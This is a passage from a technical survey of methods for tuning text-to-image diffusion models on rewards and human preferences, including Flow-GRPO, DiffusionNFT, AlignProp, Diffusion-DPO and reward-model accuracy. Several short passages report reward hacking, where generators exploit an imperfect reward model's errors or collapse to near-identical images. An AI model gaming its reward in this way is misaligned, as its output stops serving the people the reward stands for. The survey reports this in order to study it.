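Training makes the steps that led to pictures A and B more likely and those that led to C and D less likely. If A is an attractive picture of twelve pitchers and C is a smeared picture of exactly the twenty requested, the update pushes the generator toward attractive pictures with the wrong number of pitchers.

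Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary zero of Bradley–Terry scores, but after dividing by the standard deviation, a difference far too small to trust can produce as strong an update as an obvious one. For example, scores of 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all four scores are equal, the group provides no signal.

The full objective combines the advantages with DDPO's ratio and clipping and with the KL penalty:

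$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\big(\rho_t^i A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t^i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t\right]$$

Some reinforcement-learning methods train a second network to predict the expected score, then compare each image's score with that prediction. GRPO saves memory by using the group's average score instead. But *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that GRPO gives every denoising step of an image the same advantage, so the advantage still does not show which step went wrong.

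Liu and colleagues also found that training images don't need to look good. They used 10 denoising steps during training and the usual 40 afterwards, so generating each group took much less computation. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score rose from 63% to 95% on the GenEval test, which includes counting, and from 59% to 92% on writing requested text in the picture.

For counting, the reward was a rule rather than a model of human preference:

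$$r = 1-\frac{|N_{\text{drawn}}-N_{\text{requested}}|}{N_{\text{requested}}}$$

If the prompt asked for twenty pitchers, a picture with twelve would earn 0.6 and one with sixteen would earn 0.8, so the generator can improve before it gets any picture exactly right. An object detector counted the objects, so the gain shows that reinforcement learning can improve counting when the reward measures it directly. A reward model that mostly predicts attractiveness might not produce the same gain. Liu and colleagues also checked image quality with four automatic measures, including ImageReward, and found little change.

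Later researchers have kept most of this design. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses images from earlier versions of the generator and corrects for the difference between those versions and the current one. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) still combines the clipped ratio with a KL penalty towards a reference model.

### Training on the noising process

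*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does not use step probabilities. It can use any sampler to make the images, including fast deterministic ones, and keeps only the finished images and their scores. Training then adds noise to these images, and the network learns to predict the direction from image to noise, as in ordinary flow matching. Training also uses the low-scoring images to push the model away from them.

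For each prompt, the method first converts the scores into numbers between 0 and 1:

$$r = \tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{r^{\text{raw}}-\operatorname{mean}(r^{\text{raw}})}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

With $Z=1$, the four pitcher pictures get 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The loss for each picture is

$$r\,\lVert v_\theta^+-v\rVert^2+(1-r)\,\lVert v_\theta^--v\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the true direction and

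$$v_\theta^+ = v_{\text{old}}+b\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}),\qquad v_\theta^- = v_{\text{old}}-b\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}})$$

Here $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the model that made the pictures, and $b$ controls how far the new model moves from it. The second prediction is a mirror image of the first. When a bad picture trains the mirrored prediction to fit it, the real model moves in the opposite direction. For one picture considered alone, the loss is lowest at

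$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}}+\frac{2r-1}{b}\,(v-v_{\text{old}})$$

A score of 0.9 moves the model towards the picture, 0.1 moves it away by the same amount, and 0.5 leaves it unchanged. With Lee and colleagues' loss, even a score of 0.1 moves the model towards the picture. The difference matters because Zheng and colleagues found that training only on the good pictures made the model collapse.

*DiffusionNFT* also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without classifier-free guidance. Without guidance, the model started at only 24% on GenEval, but it reached 98% within 1,000 training steps. Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 steps to reach 95% and still needed guidance. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. DiffusionNFT's developers ran these comparisons themselves, and GenEval measures compliance with the prompt rather than human preference. *MeanFlowNFT*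 (2026) has since extended the method to generators that predict the average direction over a longer stretch of denoising instead of the direction at one moment.

### Following the reward model's gradient

Reinforcement learning discovers which changes raise the score by trying many images. A differentiable reward model can provide much more detail, because one can compute how its score would change with a small change in any pixel. The chain rule carries this information back into the generator's weights:

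$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0,c) = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}$$

Training takes prompts, starting noise and a reward network as inputs, and each update moves the image model's weights in the direction that increases the reward score fastest. Calculating how the finished image changes with the weights takes the most computation, because the image depends on the same weights through every denoising step.

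Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) report in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* how much memory their method, AlignProp, needs. Ordinary training of Stable Diffusion takes about 20 gigabytes with one image at a time. Without memory-saving techniques, backpropagating through a 50-step run would take about a terabyte, because the computer has to store the intermediate results of every layer at every step. Training a LoRA instead of all the weights cuts this to roughly 500 gigabytes. Adding gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest when needed, reduces it to 15 gigabytes but roughly doubles the computation for each update.

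Shortening the chain saves memory and can also make training more stable. When Prabhudesai and colleagues backpropagated through all the steps, the model collapsed within two passes over the training prompts and produced the same image for every prompt. Clark and colleagues, who call their method DRaFT, found that gradients grew sharply as they included more steps. If each step magnified the gradient by 10%, ten steps would multiply it by 2.6 and fifty by 117, and a few very large updates can ruin the model.

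In their earlier method, reward feedback learning (ReFL), Xu and colleagues ran most of a 40-step process without tracking gradients, stopped at a random point in the last ten steps, and had the network predict the finished image in a single step. ImageReward scored this prediction, and the gradient passed back through only that step, the minimum possible. They chose the last ten steps because the scores of predicted images were uniformly low during the first 15 steps and reliably distinguished good results from bad only after about 30. They also kept the ordinary loss on web images to prevent overfitting.

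The three teams disagree about how many steps to use. Xu and colleagues found that always using the last step made training unstable. Clark and colleagues got their best results for the computing time by using only the last step, and their scores on an aesthetic reward fell when they included more than ten. Prabhudesai and colleagues got an average reward of 2.91 with one step, 3.14 with ten and 3.30 when they drew the number at random between 0 and 50 for each update. The methods also differ in other ways, so these results do not identify a single best setting.

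Training through the last step can change more than fine detail because the generator uses the same weights at every step. When Clark and colleagues switched the LoRA on only near the end of denoising, the pictures differed from those made with it on throughout, which confirmed that the changes affected the whole process. They also made training about twice as fast by adding noise to each finished image a second time and averaging the gradients, which takes much less computation than generating another image.

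AlignProp's main human evaluation used Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 as the reward model and 2,400 training prompts. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared pairs of images, giving 500 answers for each task. They preferred AlignProp's image to the original model's for quality in 79.2% of cases, and for consistency with the prompt in 65.6%. The figures were 82.4% and 63.6% against DDPO, and 71.2% and 65.0% against ReFL. The smaller gain in consistency fits with how HPSv2's raters prioritized well-made images.

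### Speed, memory and the choice of reward

Training is much faster when the gradient is available and used. On the same four graphics processors, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. Clark and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 200 times over DDPO on an aesthetic score. They used corrected results from DDPO's developers for that comparison because the published ones came from a faulty implementation.

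| Method | Must the reward be differentiable? | What an update has to keep | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted loss | No | Finished images and scores | Bad images still attract the model |
| DDPO and DPOK | No | Every half-finished image | Noisy gradients, so many images |
| Flow-GRPO | No | Every half-finished image in a group | All steps get the same credit |
| DiffusionNFT | No | Finished images and scores | Needs bad examples to avoid collapse |
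| ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp | Yes | Intermediate results for each step in the chain | Exploding gradients and rapid overfitting |

DDPO's memory use depends on the implementation. Its gradient is a sum over denoising steps, so a program can process the steps one at a time and add up the results. A program that holds all the steps in memory at once soon runs out, which may be why the DDPO baseline in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) could track gradients through only two steps.

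Some rewards, such as an object count, an answer from a commercial vision-language model, or a person's judgement, have no usable gradient. *HERO* (2024) builds on DDPO to learn from people's feedback during training. Gradient methods first need a differentiable substitute for the reward, which can introduce errors. Clark and colleagues rewrote the JPEG compression algorithm in differentiable form, and Lamba and colleagues describe a method that trains a second network to imitate the original reward.

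A faster method also starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes sooner. Clark and colleagues saw the images improve at first and then become nearly identical, an example of reward hacking. Prabhudesai and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it can over-optimise an imperfect reward.

The only human comparison between the weighted loss and a gradient method clearly favours the gradient method, ReFL. Xu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 both ways with ImageReward and had people rank the results for 466 prompts from real users. ReFL's images beat the original model's in 58.8% of comparisons, while those from reward-weighted training beat them in only 39.5%. Lee and colleagues got seemingly contradictory results, but they used simple template prompts such as "two green dogs on the table", and their raters judged mainly whether the picture matched the prompt. Xu and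 colleagues attribute the weaker result to the weighting, which reduces the influence of poor images without removing it.

### What developers report using

By 2026, reinforcement learning was a standard part of training for at least some developers. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, 2026) describes how the image company Krea trains its model. After two stages of general training, Krea fine-tunes the model on selected examples, optimises it on preferences and then applies reinforcement learning. It therefore uses both preference optimisation and reinforcement learning rather than choosing between them. Krea excludes AI-generated images from the first stage because even a small share of them biased the model's output and limited its quality. The model does train on its own images later, during reinforcement learning, but these are scored, and it learns to imitate the higher-scoring ones.

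Krea also trains a separate language model to expand short prompts into detailed ones, again using supervised examples followed by reinforcement learning. The company aims for variety as well as quality because it thinks many image generators have converged on a narrow set of default styles. Its image model ranked in the top ten on the Artificial Analysis text-to-image leaderboard in June 2026.

Researchers at Kuaishou helped develop Flow-GRPO, and researchers at NVIDIA helped develop DiffusionNFT, both working with universities. The papers do not show that either company uses the method in a commercial image generator.

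## Training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generator on comparisons without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues developed it for language models in 2023. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists the problems DPO is meant to avoid: reinforcement learning can be unstable, every update needs freshly generated samples, the computer has to hold several large networks at once, and there is a risk of reward hacking. Wallace, Dang and colleagues adapted DPO to image generators as Diffusion-DPO in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*.

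### From a reward to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the best solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, here written with the constant $Z(c)$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$$

Reinforcement learning takes the score $r$ as given and searches for $p^*$. DPO turns the equation round and solves for the score:

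$$r(x,c) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$$

Any tuned generator therefore implies a score for every image, which depends on how much more probable the image has become than it was under the reference model. With $\beta=1$, an image that has become twice as probable gains $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Computing $Z(c)$ would take a sum over every possible image. But it is the same for two images made from the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, so it cancels:

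$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l\mid c)}\right)$$

The loss is the same one that developers use to train a reward model, but with the generator's own log probabilities in place of the scores. Lowering it makes the generator better at predicting which image the rater chose, which is only possible by changing how probable the generator makes each image.

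### Replacing the probability with denoising errors

The probability of a finished image is hard to compute, unlike that of a language model's answer, which can easily be calculated from the probability the model gives each word in turn.

Wallace and colleagues therefore apply the reward and the KL penalty to complete denoising runs. As in DPOK, the penalty on runs also limits drift in the finished images. The log probability of a run is the sum of the log probabilities of its steps.

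The sum is still inside the function $-\log\sigma$, so an update would need every step of both runs. Because this function is convex, its value at an average is never larger than the average of its values (Jensen's inequality). The researchers can therefore minimise the average loss over single steps picked at random, which is an upper bound on the original loss.

The method also needs half-finished versions of both images, but the steps that produced the images in a public dataset are no longer available. It instead adds noise to the finished images, as in ordinary training. Unlike the previous step, this is only an approximation and does not guarantee a bound.

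What remains is the log probability of a single step, which comes down to a squared error. Let $e_\theta(x)=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$ be the trained model's error in estimating the noise added to image $x$, and $e_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the reference model's error on the same noised image. The final loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[\big(e_\theta(x_w)-e_{\text{ref}}(x_w)\big)-\big(e_\theta(x_l)-e_{\text{ref}}(x_l)\big)\big]\Big)$$

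Training takes a pair of images, adds noise to both at the same step number, and has the trained model and the reference model estimate the noise. The loss falls when the trained model's error, relative to the reference model's, drops more on the preferred image than on the rejected one. The factor $\beta$ includes the number of denoising steps, and the researchers got good results with values from 2,000 to 5,000. For flow-matching generators, the loss uses the error in the predicted direction instead of the error in the predicted noise, as in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025).

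Suppose a rater preferred a picture of exactly twenty cream pitchers to a picture of twelve. With errors averaged over all the values in the noised grid, the four numbers might be:

| Picture | Reference model's error | Trained model's error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, twenty pitchers | 0.1500 | 0.1496 | −0.0004 |
| Rejected, twelve pitchers | 0.1400 | 0.1401 | +0.0001 |

The difference between the changes is −0.0005. With $\beta=2000$, the sigmoid receives 1.0, so the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. At the start of training, the two networks are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta=5000$, the same difference would give a probability of 0.92. Changing the model further would then reduce the loss only a little, which is how a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference.

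### The Diffusion-DPO experiment

Wallace and colleagues used the larger version of Pick-a-Pic. They removed ties, which made up about 12% of the data, leaving 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged each test comparison, and the majority vote decided the result.

The workers preferred the tuned SDXL to the original for 70.0% of the 1,632 prompts in PartiPrompts, a standard test set, and for 64.7% of the 3,200 prompts in the HPSv2 test set. Results on PartiPrompts were similar when workers judged only the images' looks or only their match with the prompt. The tuned model also beat the full SDXL system, which adds a second network to refine the images, in 69% of cases on PartiPrompts and 64% on HPSv2. The tuned model has 3.5 billion parameters, while the full system has 6.6 billion. The tuned model's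 images tended towards vivid colours, dramatic lighting and fine detail, and the researchers concede that some people may prefer quieter scenes.

The score implied by the tuned SDXL also predicted 72.0% of the choices in Pick-a-Pic's validation set, compared with 64.2% for PickScore. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 the figure was 60.8%. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports only 48.3% for Diffusion-DPO, which is no better than guessing. The two teams may have used different test pairs or estimated the score differently. The later team raised accuracy to 60.1%, and Diffusion-DPO's average win rate on Pick-a-Pic prompts from about 69% to 79%, by using more exploration and a loss that accounts for the denoising step.

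### Fresh choices in every round

Diffusion-DPO can learn from any pair of images, whoever or whatever made them. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, have people judge images that the model has just generated. Their method, D3PO, treats each denoising step as a decision, as DDPO does. The derivation is the same as before, except that the score of an image becomes the value of a decision, meaning the total reward to expect after it. Each step then has its own loss:

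$$L_t = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}\right)$$

The program has recorded the steps the sampler took, so it can compute these probabilities exactly. Working step by step also saves memory, because each step takes about 6 gigabytes even with LoRA, and processing a whole run at once would take more than 100.

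Raters see only the finished pictures, since a half-finished one is mostly noise. Yang and colleagues assume that every denoising step that led to the preferred picture was better than the matching step for the other picture. This assumption is as crude as giving every step the same advantage in GRPO, but with 20 steps it turns one human choice into 20 training examples.

After each round, the tuned model becomes the reference model for the next, so the penalty limits how far the model moves in each round but not in total.

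D3PO suits faults that no reward model could detect at the time, such as deformed hands. For the prompt "1 hand", the researchers sorted 1,000 images per round into deformed and normal, and treated every normal hand as preferable to every deformed one. The share of normal hands rose over five rounds. To make pictures match their prompts better, the researchers had 16 people judge pairs of images for 4,000 prompts in each of ten rounds, which required at least 40,000 comparisons. Other raters compared four models on 300 prompts. They favoured D3PO in 55.7% of cases, against 18.7% for reward-weighted training, 14.7% for the original model and 11% for a model trained only on the preferred images.

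### Learning from likes and dislikes

Many websites collect likes but few collect comparisons. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, need only a like or a dislike for each image. Their method, Diffusion-KTO, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\;U\!\left(w\left[\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}-Q_{\text{ref}}\right]\right)$$

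where $w$ is 1 for a liked image and −1 for a disliked one. The term $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is the model's average change on unrelated images, or zero if that average is negative. A liked image thus counts as a gain only if the model has raised its probability by more than this baseline, which does the job of the second image in a pair.

KT stands for Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Li and colleagues tried several shapes for $U$, and the sigmoid, the only one with this property, worked best. Its slope is 0.25 at the reference point and only 0.045 three units away in either direction, whereas the DPO loss has a slope of 0.95 for a pair three units on the wrong side. Diffusion-KTO therefore changes the model little in response to examples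 that strongly contradict it, some of which are labelling mistakes, and soon stops pushing down the probability of images the model is already unlikely to generate.

A small experiment with points on a plane illustrates the second effect. Training with a utility shaped like the DPO loss pushed the model away from the undesirable points so strongly that it also left the region of the desirable ones.

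The researchers had no real likes, so they derived them from the comparisons in Pick-a-Pic. They counted an image as liked if it had won at least one comparison, which gave 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked images. A good image that lost its only comparison to a better one therefore counts as disliked. People preferred the tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the original in 75% of cases and to the Diffusion-DPO version in 69%. Both figures are rough, especially the second, because the study collected only 300 answers in all.

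When liked and disliked images aren't paired, the two groups can also differ in subject. If most of the disliked images happen to show cats, the model may learn to avoid cats. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* and propose a method that needs no disliked images.

### Ranking good examples above the model's own images

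Their method, Diffusion-DRO, takes a set of images that people are known to like and trains the generator to rank them above whatever it currently draws for the same prompts. Let $G(x)=e_{\text{ref}}(x)-e_\theta(x)$ be the trained model's improvement over the reference model in denoising image $x$. For an example $\bar x$ and one of the generator's own images $x$, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\max\big(m,\;G(x)-G(\bar x)\big)$$

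For the generator's own images, the target is the noise estimate of a recent copy of the model, so training pushes the new model away from that copy's estimates. Once the example is far enough ahead of the generated image, the loss stays at the threshold $m$ and the pair has no further effect. The program refreshes the copy at intervals, which keeps the rejected images up to date.

In the experiments, however, the feedback came from the reward model HPSv2 rather than from users. Wu and colleagues used it to score the images in Pick-a-Pic and kept the best 500 as examples. In their user study, people preferred the result to the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 75% of cases, to Diffusion-KTO in 66.7% and to Diffusion-DPO in 56.7%. The two rival models had first trained on the same 500 images, so the examples alone do not explain the difference. But the narrow lead over Diffusion-DPO suggests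 that they explain much of it.

### When the loss falls and the images get worse

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the model's error on the two pictures. Suppose the trained model's errors on the two pitcher pictures were 0.1502 and 0.1407 instead of 0.1496 and 0.1401. The changes would be +0.0002 and +0.0007. Their difference would still be −0.0005 and the loss would still be 0.31, even though the model would have become worse at denoising both pictures, including the one the rater preferred.

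*Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the denoising errors on preferred and rejected images while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. The gap between the errors widened as intended, but both errors rose, and with long training the pictures became oversaturated and developed odd textures. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the same problem in a small language model, where the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers both fell while the gap between them grew. The denoising approximation therefore cannot be the only cause.

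The two pictures in a pair have the same prompt and often similar content, so a change to the weights that spoils one is likely to spoil the other. Fu and colleagues weaken the push away from the rejected image whenever it would harm the preferred one. They multiply the rejected image's gradient by

$$\lambda = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\lVert g_w\rVert^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two errors with respect to the network's output, and $\mu$ is a safety margin. They cap $\lambda$ at 1 and also set it to 1 when the gradients are unrelated or opposed. If the gradients overlap so much that the product $g_w\cdot g_l$ is twice $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, the push is halved even with no safety margin. For small enough steps, the preferred image's error should then not rise, though the guarantee is only approximate because the exact calculation would need gradients for all the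 weights. The correction adds almost nothing to the training time.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the corrected model's images scored higher than those of plain Diffusion-DPO in 78.6% of cases on HPSv2 and 66.1% on PickScore. On CLIP the two models were nearly even, at 52.5%. These are all automatic scores, and no people compared the images.

*PrefPI* (2026) caps how much the rejected sample can contribute to the loss, which made repeated rounds of Diffusion-DPO much more stable. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes the damage from Diffusion-DPO to drift away from realistic images. Its correction beat Diffusion-DPO on nearly all the automatic scores it compared, with win rates between 46.6% and 65.4%.

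### Pairs from older generators

Fu and colleagues also trained models on only the preferred images, ignoring the rejected ones. This raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's average ImageReward score from −0.05 to 0.66, more than plain Diffusion-DPO (0.17) or the corrected version (0.62). With SDXL, it lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.85, while plain Diffusion-DPO raised it to 1.02 and the corrected version to 1.03.

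The age of the pairs explains this. The images in Pick-a-Pic come from an early test version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, a tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They are better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws, so imitating the winners improves it, but the finished SDXL already draws better images than the winners. Wallace and colleagues had also found that any amount of training on the preferred images made SDXL worse. DPO still improved it, because a comparison between two mediocre images can show how the model should change without training it to copy either one.

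Old collections of comparisons are of limited use for training newer generators. *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (2025) argues that DPO assumes pairs drawn from the model's own output, and that the pairs in Pick-a-Pic don't meet this assumption. If a current generator never draws six-fingered hands, it learns little from a rater's preference for five fingers over six. *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (2026) points out that many old collections also contain only one pair per prompt.

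In *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), DPO on Pick-a-Pic did worse than DPO on pairs that the model generated during training. Making new pairs with the current model could therefore help, but someone has to judge them.

### Unclear and wrong labels

At the start of training, the DPO loss gives every pair the same weight, whether nine in ten raters would agree on it or only six in ten. Later, it gives the most weight to pairs whose labels contradict the model's ranking, and some of those labels are wrong.

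Wallace and colleagues found that a reward model can improve this kind of training by relabelling the data. They discarded the human labels in Pick-a-Pic, used PickScore to pick the winner of each pair, and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 again. In human evaluations on PartiPrompts, its win rate against the original model was 63.3%, up from 59.8% with the human labels. The researchers regard this as a form of data cleaning, since PickScore was trained on choices from the same web app and probably averages out some individual errors.

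Developers who collect their own data can remove unclear cases before training. For the image generator LongCat-Image, annotators scored six pictures per prompt from 1 to 5. According to the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), the developers discarded every picture that scored 3 and paired pictures scoring 4 or 5 with pictures scoring 1 or 2. During training, they also tried skipping examples that produced suspicious gradients.

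Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, correct for wrong labels statistically. They had human labels for 1,250 pairs and let a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, label 3,750 more. Where both kinds of label exist, the difference between them shows how the machine errs. The training target for such a pair is

$$\hat w = \hat z + \frac{n_{\text{human}}+n_{\text{machine}}}{n_{\text{human}}}\,(z-\hat z)$$

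where $z$ is the human label and $\hat z$ the machine's, each 1 or 0 depending on which image won. The fraction here is 4. If the machine answers 1 and the person 0, the target is $1+4(0-1)=-3$. This looks absurd for a single pair, but three similar pairs without a human label probably contain the same mistake. Their targets of 1 and the −3 average to 0, the right answer.

With SDXL, the corrected loss gave an average PickScore of 22.83, practically the same as the 22.84 from human labels for all 5,000 pairs. Mixing human and machine labels without the correction gave 22.61. The corrected loss's 0.22 advantage over this mixture corresponds to a win rate of only about 55% under the Bradley–Terry formula. On a second dataset, all the DPO versions scored nearly the same, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5 the uncorrected mixture had a slightly higher PickScore. The evaluation again relied on reward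 models, along with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Who labels the pairs

DPO trains without a reward model, but it still requires labels showing which image in each pair is better. In some commercial projects, people supply these labels. For Qwen-Image, annotators compared several images generated from the same prompt and marked the best and the worst, or reported that all were unsatisfactory.

In research, a reward model often decides which picture in a pair is better. For one of its experiments, *FlowCPO* (2026) generated 16 pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and paired the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. These pairs match the generator's own output, but the labels contain any systematic error of the scorer. If the scorer overrates glossy pictures, the winners will be glossy, and picking the extremes of 16 strengthens this bias more than picking from two. Because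 the pairs stay fixed during training, the generator has less opportunity to exploit the scorer's errors than in reinforcement learning. Repeated rounds with new pairs would restore some of that opportunity.

The same paper also uses about 10,000 pairs that volunteers had labelled. Those images came from other generators, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, so the volunteers were not judging the output of the model being trained.

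Developers also combine human and machine labels, and DPO and reward-model training. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes DPO on a mixture of human and machine-generated preferences, followed by GRPO with several reward models. *Z-Image* (2025) reports using DPO mainly for qualities with a right answer, such as whether text in an image is spelled correctly. Its developers found that choosing pairs by hand was too slow for a large dataset. A vision-language model proposed the pairs, and people removed the bad ones.

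## How well reward models predict what raters choose

A reward model can replace raters in labeling pairs of images for DPO, comparing a new generator with older ones, or choosing which of many images to show a user. Researchers test these abilities separately, and a reward model can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Three tests

The most common test uses pairs of images that people have already compared. The reward model scores both images in each pair, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen image higher. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model with high accuracy could label pairs in place of a rater, at least for similar images.

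Ranking whole generators is easier than predicting single choices because random errors average out over many prompts. Suppose people prefer generator A's image to generator B's for 60% of prompts, and a reward model matches people's choices only 65% of the time, whichever generator they favour. The model then favours A in 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 53% of comparisons. With 100 prompts it would put A ahead about 73% of the time, and with 1,000 prompts about 97%. A model that is too unreliable to label single pairs could therefore replace people in comparing generators. But averaging does not remove a consistent bias. If B's images are glossier and the model overrates glossy images enough to favour B, adding prompts makes it more likely to rank B first.

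In the remaining test, the reward model picks the best of many images made from one prompt. The highest-scoring of 100 images is often one the model overrates, because a large error in an image's favour helps it reach the top. A good result would mean the model could filter a generator's output for users. This test is also the closest to training, which favours the images with the highest scores.

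### Accuracy on pairs

Ma and colleagues compared reward models on the test sets of four collections. The table gives the models' accuracies in per cent, along with human figures from the teams that built the three older collections.

| Who or what predicts the choice | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test | HPSv2 test | HPSv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 60.8 | 57.1 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
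| Aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt | 56.8 | 57.4 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 61.6 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 72.8 | 66.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| Another person | 68.0 | 65.3 | 78.1 | – |

Measured accuracy depends more on the test set than on the reward model. HPSv2 correctly predicts 83.3% of choices on its own test set and 65.7% on ImageReward's, and agreement between people falls by a similar amount. A reward model's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree on the same images.

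Models also do better on the kind of data they were trained on. PickScore is almost 7 points ahead of HPSv2 on Pick-a-Pic but 3.5 points behind it on HPSv2's test. ImageReward is an exception, since HPSv2 slightly beats it even on ImageReward's own test.

The aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt, yet it predicts raters' choices with 76.8% accuracy on HPSv2's test, compared with 74.0% for ImageReward. Appearance alone is evidently enough to predict most choices in that test. On Pick-a-Pic, where users wrote their own prompts and compared images from a few similar generators, the same predictor does no better than guessing.

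Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance "superhuman" because it scored 70.5% at predicting raters' choices, while people scored only 68.0%. These people were described as "expert" raters but were friends and colleagues of the researchers. Both scores include half points for ties, which raises the score for guessing to 56.8%. The test has 500 comparisons, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and chance could easily account for the 2.5-point lead.

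HPSv3's reported figures may also be slightly high. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) retested it and measured 74.0% on HPSv3's own test and 67.3% on Pick-a-Pic.

### How a model can beat a person

Suppose a share $q$ of people prefer the left-hand image of a pair. Two people chosen at random agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. A model that always predicts the majority's choice matches a random person's choice with probability $q$ or $1-q$, whichever is larger. If 70% of people prefer the left-hand image, two people agree 58% of the time, while the model matches a random person's choice 70% of the time.

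Two people agree on 78.1% of choices, and HPSv2 predicts people's choices more accurately than that. Wu, Hao and colleagues attribute this to training on many people's choices, which averages out the personal likes and dislikes that do not help to predict what somebody else will choose, so the model does not need better judgement than a person.

Disagreement also limits how accurate any model can be. If two raters agree on a share $a$ of pairs, the best possible accuracy at predicting one rater's choices lies in the range

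$$a \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The lower value applies if people are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, and the upper value if every pair is equally disputed. The limit is between 65% and 78% for ImageReward's data, with $a=0.653$, and between 78% and 87% for HPSv2's data. HPSv3 scores 85.4% on HPSv2's data, which is near the top of the range, so that test can hardly show any further improvement.

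These limits apply when predictions are scored against one person's choice. When they are scored against the majority's choice, a perfect model would reach 100%, and people also score higher. On HPSv2's data, one person agreed with the averaged ranking of several people in 85.0% of cases. HPSv2's 83.3% is therefore higher than people score when predicting one person's choice, but lower than they score when predicting the average.

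Xu and colleagues made similar comparisons on 40 prompts. ImageReward agreed with individual members of the annotator group it learned from 65.3% of the time, as often as they agreed with one another. It agreed with the researchers less often than they agreed with each other (64.5% versus 71.2%). ImageReward matched the annotators' majority choice 70.5% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the researchers. The figure for single annotators was only 53.9%, which is odd because a person should agree with a majority at least as often as with another individual.

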